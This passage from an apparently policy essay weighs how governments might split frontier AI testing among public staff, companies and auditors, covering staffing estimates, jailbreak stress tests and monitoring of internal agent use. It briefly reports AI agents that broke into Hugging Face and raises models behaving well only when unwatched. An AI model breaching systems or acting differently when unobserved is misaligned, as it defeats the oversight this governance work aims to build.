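They also found that in several industries, including aviation and health care, public bodies first learned from continued access to companies' information and later let private auditors do more. This suggests that a government should begin by running more tests than it means to keep, because it can later hand over the tests it understands but will struggle to take over any it has never run.

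### Where the staffing estimate comes from

The estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public auditors is based mainly on a simple ratio. Stein and colleagues divided the number of public audit staff in each industry by that industry's revenue, then multiplied the result by $25 billion, the size of the American generative AI industry in 2024.

| Audit | Public staff | Staff per $1 billion of revenue | Staff for a $25 billion AI industry |
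|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plant cybersecurity | 36 | 67 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aircraft | 1,822 | 29 | 600–900 |
| Power grid cybersecurity | 11 | 14 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,207 | 6.5 | 100–200 |
| Credit ratings | 30 | 0.2 | Under 30 |

The nuclear figure is the least reliable. Stein and colleagues use a chain of assumptions to estimate the nuclear cybersecurity market at $0.36 billion, but 36 staff for a market of that size would be 100 per billion dollars, not 67. Revenue is also a poor guide to the amount of testing, as they acknowledge. If AI revenue grew to $250 billion while the same six companies released the same number of models, the aviation ratio would give about 7,200 staff for the same work.

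Eleven experts from AI companies, regulators, universities and non-profits estimated how many testers one model would need. They said running a benchmark would take one to three people for a week. If the risks proved high, a thorough attempt to draw out a dangerous ability would take 10 to 100 people for a month. They gave that range both for specialists questioning the model at length and for tests that use scaffolds or the model's internals.

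A government that did both for 12 new models a year would need between 20 and 200 full-time testers. The Institute for Progress's budget implies $454,000 per employee, so the testers would cost between $9 million and $91 million a year. Twenty testers would be nearly all of the American centre's present staff, and 200 would be more than the institute's fully equipped centre would have. The experts gave their answers in early 2024, before AI agents could do much of a tester's routine work, so the top of the range may now be too high.

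### Choosing who writes a test

Thurnherr and colleagues deal only with developing evaluations, which includes deciding what to measure, writing the tasks and building the scaffold. They describe four ways to do this. A government institute can develop the test itself, which protects secrets and keeps the work independent of the company, but costs a lot and does nothing to build up outside evaluators. It can hire experts to develop the test jointly, which brings in specialist knowledge but takes coordination. It can fund third parties, who are freer to experiment but harder to supervise. Or the company can develop the test, voluntarily or under a legal duty, which is cheap and draws on the company's expertise but creates a conflict of interest.

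Thurnherr and colleagues propose nine criteria for choosing between these routes, though their memo numbers only eight separately. The last column below is a rough reading of whom each criterion tends to favour.

| Criterion | Question | Tends to favour |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the danger | Who understands the virus or the weapon? | Specialists, wherever they work |
| Secrecy | Does the test need classified information? | Government |
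| Urgency | Could harm come soon, with no good test available? | Whoever is fastest, often the company |
| Incentives | Who wants to prevent this harm as much as the public does? | Government |
| Model access | Does the developer of the test need the model's internals? | The company |
| Cost | Who can pay for experts, data and computing? | The company |
| Technical skill | Who can get the best performance out of a model? | The company and a few outside groups |
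| Verifiability | Could officials tell if the test didn't work? | Anyone, if the answer is yes |

To assign a testing task, the government first rules out anyone who lacks the necessary skills, clearance, access or money, then compares the rest on speed and independence. If a capable developer's interests differ from the public's, officials ask whether they would notice a faulty test, and how soon.

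The criteria often conflict. If a new model seems able to attack water-treatment plants in a way that no existing test covers, the company might write a test in a week, while a government team might need three months. Urgency is then a reason to assign the test to the company, even though incentives favour the government. Thurnherr and colleagues give no weights for the criteria and say their framework is not a detailed algorithm.

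As a partial solution, officials could use the company's quick test if they were able to check it, and later replace it with their own. The need for secrecy can also conflict with the need for technical skill. A chemist with a security clearance may never have built a scaffold, and may need help from an experienced engineer who has no clearance. Joint development suits that case, though the engineer can work only on the unclassified parts until cleared.

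### Five tasks for one model

Neither paper discusses exactly the five tasks below, so the table applies their reasoning to a frontier model close to release. Thurnherr and colleagues' method covers only writing tests, so the table extends it to cover the last two tasks.

| Task | Stein and colleagues' method | Thurnherr and colleagues' method | Assignment | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons test that needs classified knowledge | Public body | Public body | Government staff | Only people with clearance can recognise a dangerous answer |
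| General capability benchmark | Private auditors with public oversight | Third parties or the company | The company runs it, using questions that an outside group wrote | It is cheap, standard and easy to repeat |
| Stress test of safeguards | Public body | Third parties and the company | The company tests throughout, and government attacks the final version | Finding no weakness proves little unless the tester wanted to find one |
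| Monitoring of the company's internal use | Private auditors with public oversight | The company | The company monitors, and outside evaluators inside the company check | Only the company can watch its systems all day |
| Check that the company follows its own framework | Private auditors with public oversight | Third parties | An outside auditor whom the government assigns | It mostly needs documents and interviews |

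The methods give the same result for the weapons test. Thurnherr and colleagues consider a similar case, in which a model might give detailed instructions for advanced bioweapons, and conclude that public bodies are capable of running the test and suitable for it. But they warn against exaggerating the need for clearances. Much of the danger in biology comes from ordinary laboratory help, such as working out why a culture died, and testers can measure that without classified information. A government short of cleared biologists should keep them for the classified part and let others test the rest.

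Thurnherr and colleagues disagree more with Stein and colleagues about who should test for dangerous abilities that can be measured with public information. For hacking tests that use only a model's answers, and for studies of whether a model helps novices with biology, Thurnherr and colleagues would fund third parties and perhaps also require companies to develop some tests. Stein and colleagues put more weight on the size and uncertainty of the possible harm, which favours testing by a public body or an auditor it appoints. A grant to an independent group could satisfy both if the government chose the group and judged the results.

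The clearest disagreement is over the safeguards test. Stein and colleagues consider it critical because it may require access to the model's internals and its results could help an attacker. The criteria of Thurnherr and colleagues favour the company and funded outsiders, who have the access and the skill, and whose successes are easy to verify because an official can try any jailbreak they report.

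An official can verify a reported jailbreak by repeating it, but can't verify a failure to find one in the same way. If the company reports 500 hours of attacks without a jailbreak, its testers may have been unskilled or half-hearted. The company should keep attacking its own safeguards because it has to repair them, but a government team should also attack the version that the company plans to release. UK AISI has got past the safeguards of every system it tested, so government staff can do this well.

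A company can run a benchmark with a fixed set of questions as well as anyone. An outside group can write the questions without access to the new model and keep them private until the test. Thurnherr and colleagues also suggest that companies register certain internal safety tests in advance. A company that had registered ten tests would then find it awkward to publish only the seven best results.

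Monitoring internal use fits both methods badly because it never ends. The company has to do it, but someone else should check whether the monitors cover what the agents do, whether they flag harmful behaviour, and whether anyone follows up. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026) argue that such checks need employee-like access. They want outside evaluators to work continuously inside the company and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the company's board or a similar body, and to a government body if that failed. A government could send its own staff instead, but it would have to keep several people in each company all year, and it probably can't spare them from the tests that only it can do.

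The framework check is the easiest task to assign to firms. Illinois's AI safety law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026 (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026), already requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance. The White House accord also provides for an outside auditor, but the Associated Press describes all of its steps as voluntary. In both cases the company chooses its auditor. The experience of the factories in Gujarat shows why the government should choose the auditor instead.

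### The minimum a government must keep

A government that assigned all five tasks to firms would still have to keep some work for itself. In a 2011 policy letter on contracting, the Obama administration reserved "inherently governmental" functions for federal employees because they are so closely tied to the public interest. It separately defined a "critical" function as one that an agency needs to "maintain control of its mission and operations", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions*. Under the letter, a contractor may write the technical assessment of a bid, but officials need enough time and knowledge to weigh the alternatives themselves.

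The distinction between inherently governmental and critical functions is useful here even though an AI company that tests its own model isn't a government contractor. Deciding how much risk the public should accept is inherently governmental. Judging whether a test is any good is a critical function, because officials who can't do so have to rely on what the company tells them.

The government must be able to set which dangers companies have to test for, how hard the testers must try, and which results call for stronger safeguards.

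The government team also has to recheck a sample of the companies' results. In a hypothetical year when companies submit 40 test results and three are seriously wrong, repeating eight at random gives the team about a 50% chance of picking at least one of the three. Repeating 16 raises the chance to about 80%. The team can do better than random selection by choosing the results that matter most or look strangest, as long as companies can't predict the choice.

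Rechecking doesn't help if officials repeat the company's mistake, such as the limit of 10 million tokens in the invented hospital case. People mostly learn to notice such mistakes by running tests themselves. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) predicts that leading companies will always do much of the most advanced evaluation, but argues that regulators can't audit them effectively without a more sophisticated evaluation practice of their own. A government should therefore keep at least one difficult kind of test in-house, even if an outsider could do it more cheaply.

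Finally, a government must be able to act in an emergency. It needs people with clearances whom it can reach at night, computers that can run the model, and the legal power to stop a release or a training run. It must also arrange access beforehand. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, staff from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. According to Charnock and colleagues, these investigators could not query the model involved or directly see the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Government officials who arrived without an access agreement would probably do no better.

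A government that left everything else to outsiders would still need roughly 20 to 30 people to check a small industry's reports. Weapons tests would require more, since Stein and colleagues assume that gathering the evidence on a single threat may take up to a dozen people. Three teams of that size, for biology, chemistry and hacking, would bring the total to about 60 people and the cost to about $27 million a year, the same amount the White House requested for the American centre for 2027. The centre might need less if the NSA and other agencies supplied some of the testers, but its present $10 million pays for only about 22 people.

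### Duplicated work and slower releases

Companies can object that this mixture makes them pay for tests that the government then repeats, while customers wait. The staff costs are small for an industry with billions in revenue, but the delay could cost much more. If the company's tests take four weeks, the government's weapons test four and its attack on the safeguards two, testing takes ten weeks when they run one after another and four when they run at the same time. In the earlier hypothetical example, a month's delay cost a company $100 million in profit. At that rate, the extra six weeks would cost about $140 million, around five times the annual budget of the 60-person body.

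This is a good argument against running tests one after another, but a much weaker one against having several testers. Government staff can prepare the weapons test while the company is still training the model, and evaluators who already work inside the company don't need a separate slot before launch. The attack on the safeguards is harder to do early because it requires a nearly final version of the model. Charnock and colleagues accept that hosting evaluators takes employees' time and may slow or displace other work. They suggest standard contracts and a staff member to coordinate the visit.

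The most wasteful duplication may be between governments. If the US, the UK and the EU each demanded a weapons test, a company would have to support three teams asking much the same questions. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that institutes in countries with frontier companies might run highly critical evaluations on behalf of the others. That would save time, but the other governments would have to trust a result they couldn't check. The White House's request in September to withhold new models from the British suggests that such trust is scarce.

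Government deliberately repeats some of the companies' tests. Repeating a fifth of the benchmarks takes little work, because each takes a few people about a week, and it gives companies a reason to be careful with the rest. Repeating all of them would take five times as much work and probably wouldn't make companies proportionally more careful.

### Oversight in name only

Others doubt that officials can judge the work. *Nirvana AI Governance* (2025) argues that anyone who proposes government audits must show that the government would do better than companies, not just that companies have failings. In its view, governments lack expertise, handle information poorly and react slowly. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that fixed pay scales and slow hiring keep experts out of government, and argues that competing private bodies would cope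 better than a single public regulator.

Brundage and colleagues share some of these doubts. They also like private auditing because it avoids giving any one institution too much power over AI. But they think a purely private system would be inadequate, so they propose one that is "predominantly private in execution but publicly overseen". A non-profit "auditor of auditors" would write standards for the government to approve, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. A similar body already supervises the accountants who audit American public companies. Their plan would fit the last two rows of the table well, but would probably move much of the safeguards test, and perhaps some of the weapons work, to private auditors.

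Doubts about government skill are a good reason to assign the benchmark, the framework check and most of the work on internal monitoring to firms. They are a weaker reason to assign the other two tasks, because private testers can't easily work with the most secret weapons knowledge and British officials have already shown that they can break safeguards. Even when government uses private auditors, it needs enough expertise to recognise a bad one. The FAA lacked that kind of expertise with Boeing's flight-control software.

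False reassurance is still a danger, but a government could reduce it by publishing, for each model, a short list of the tests its own staff ran, the results they rechecked and the results they took on trust. It should also refuse to certify anything nobody yet knows how to measure, such as whether a model that behaves well in tests would also do so when all the evidence available to it indicated that no one was watching. With its present staff, the American centre would have to list most results as taken on trust, which would show Congress how much testing $10 million pays for.
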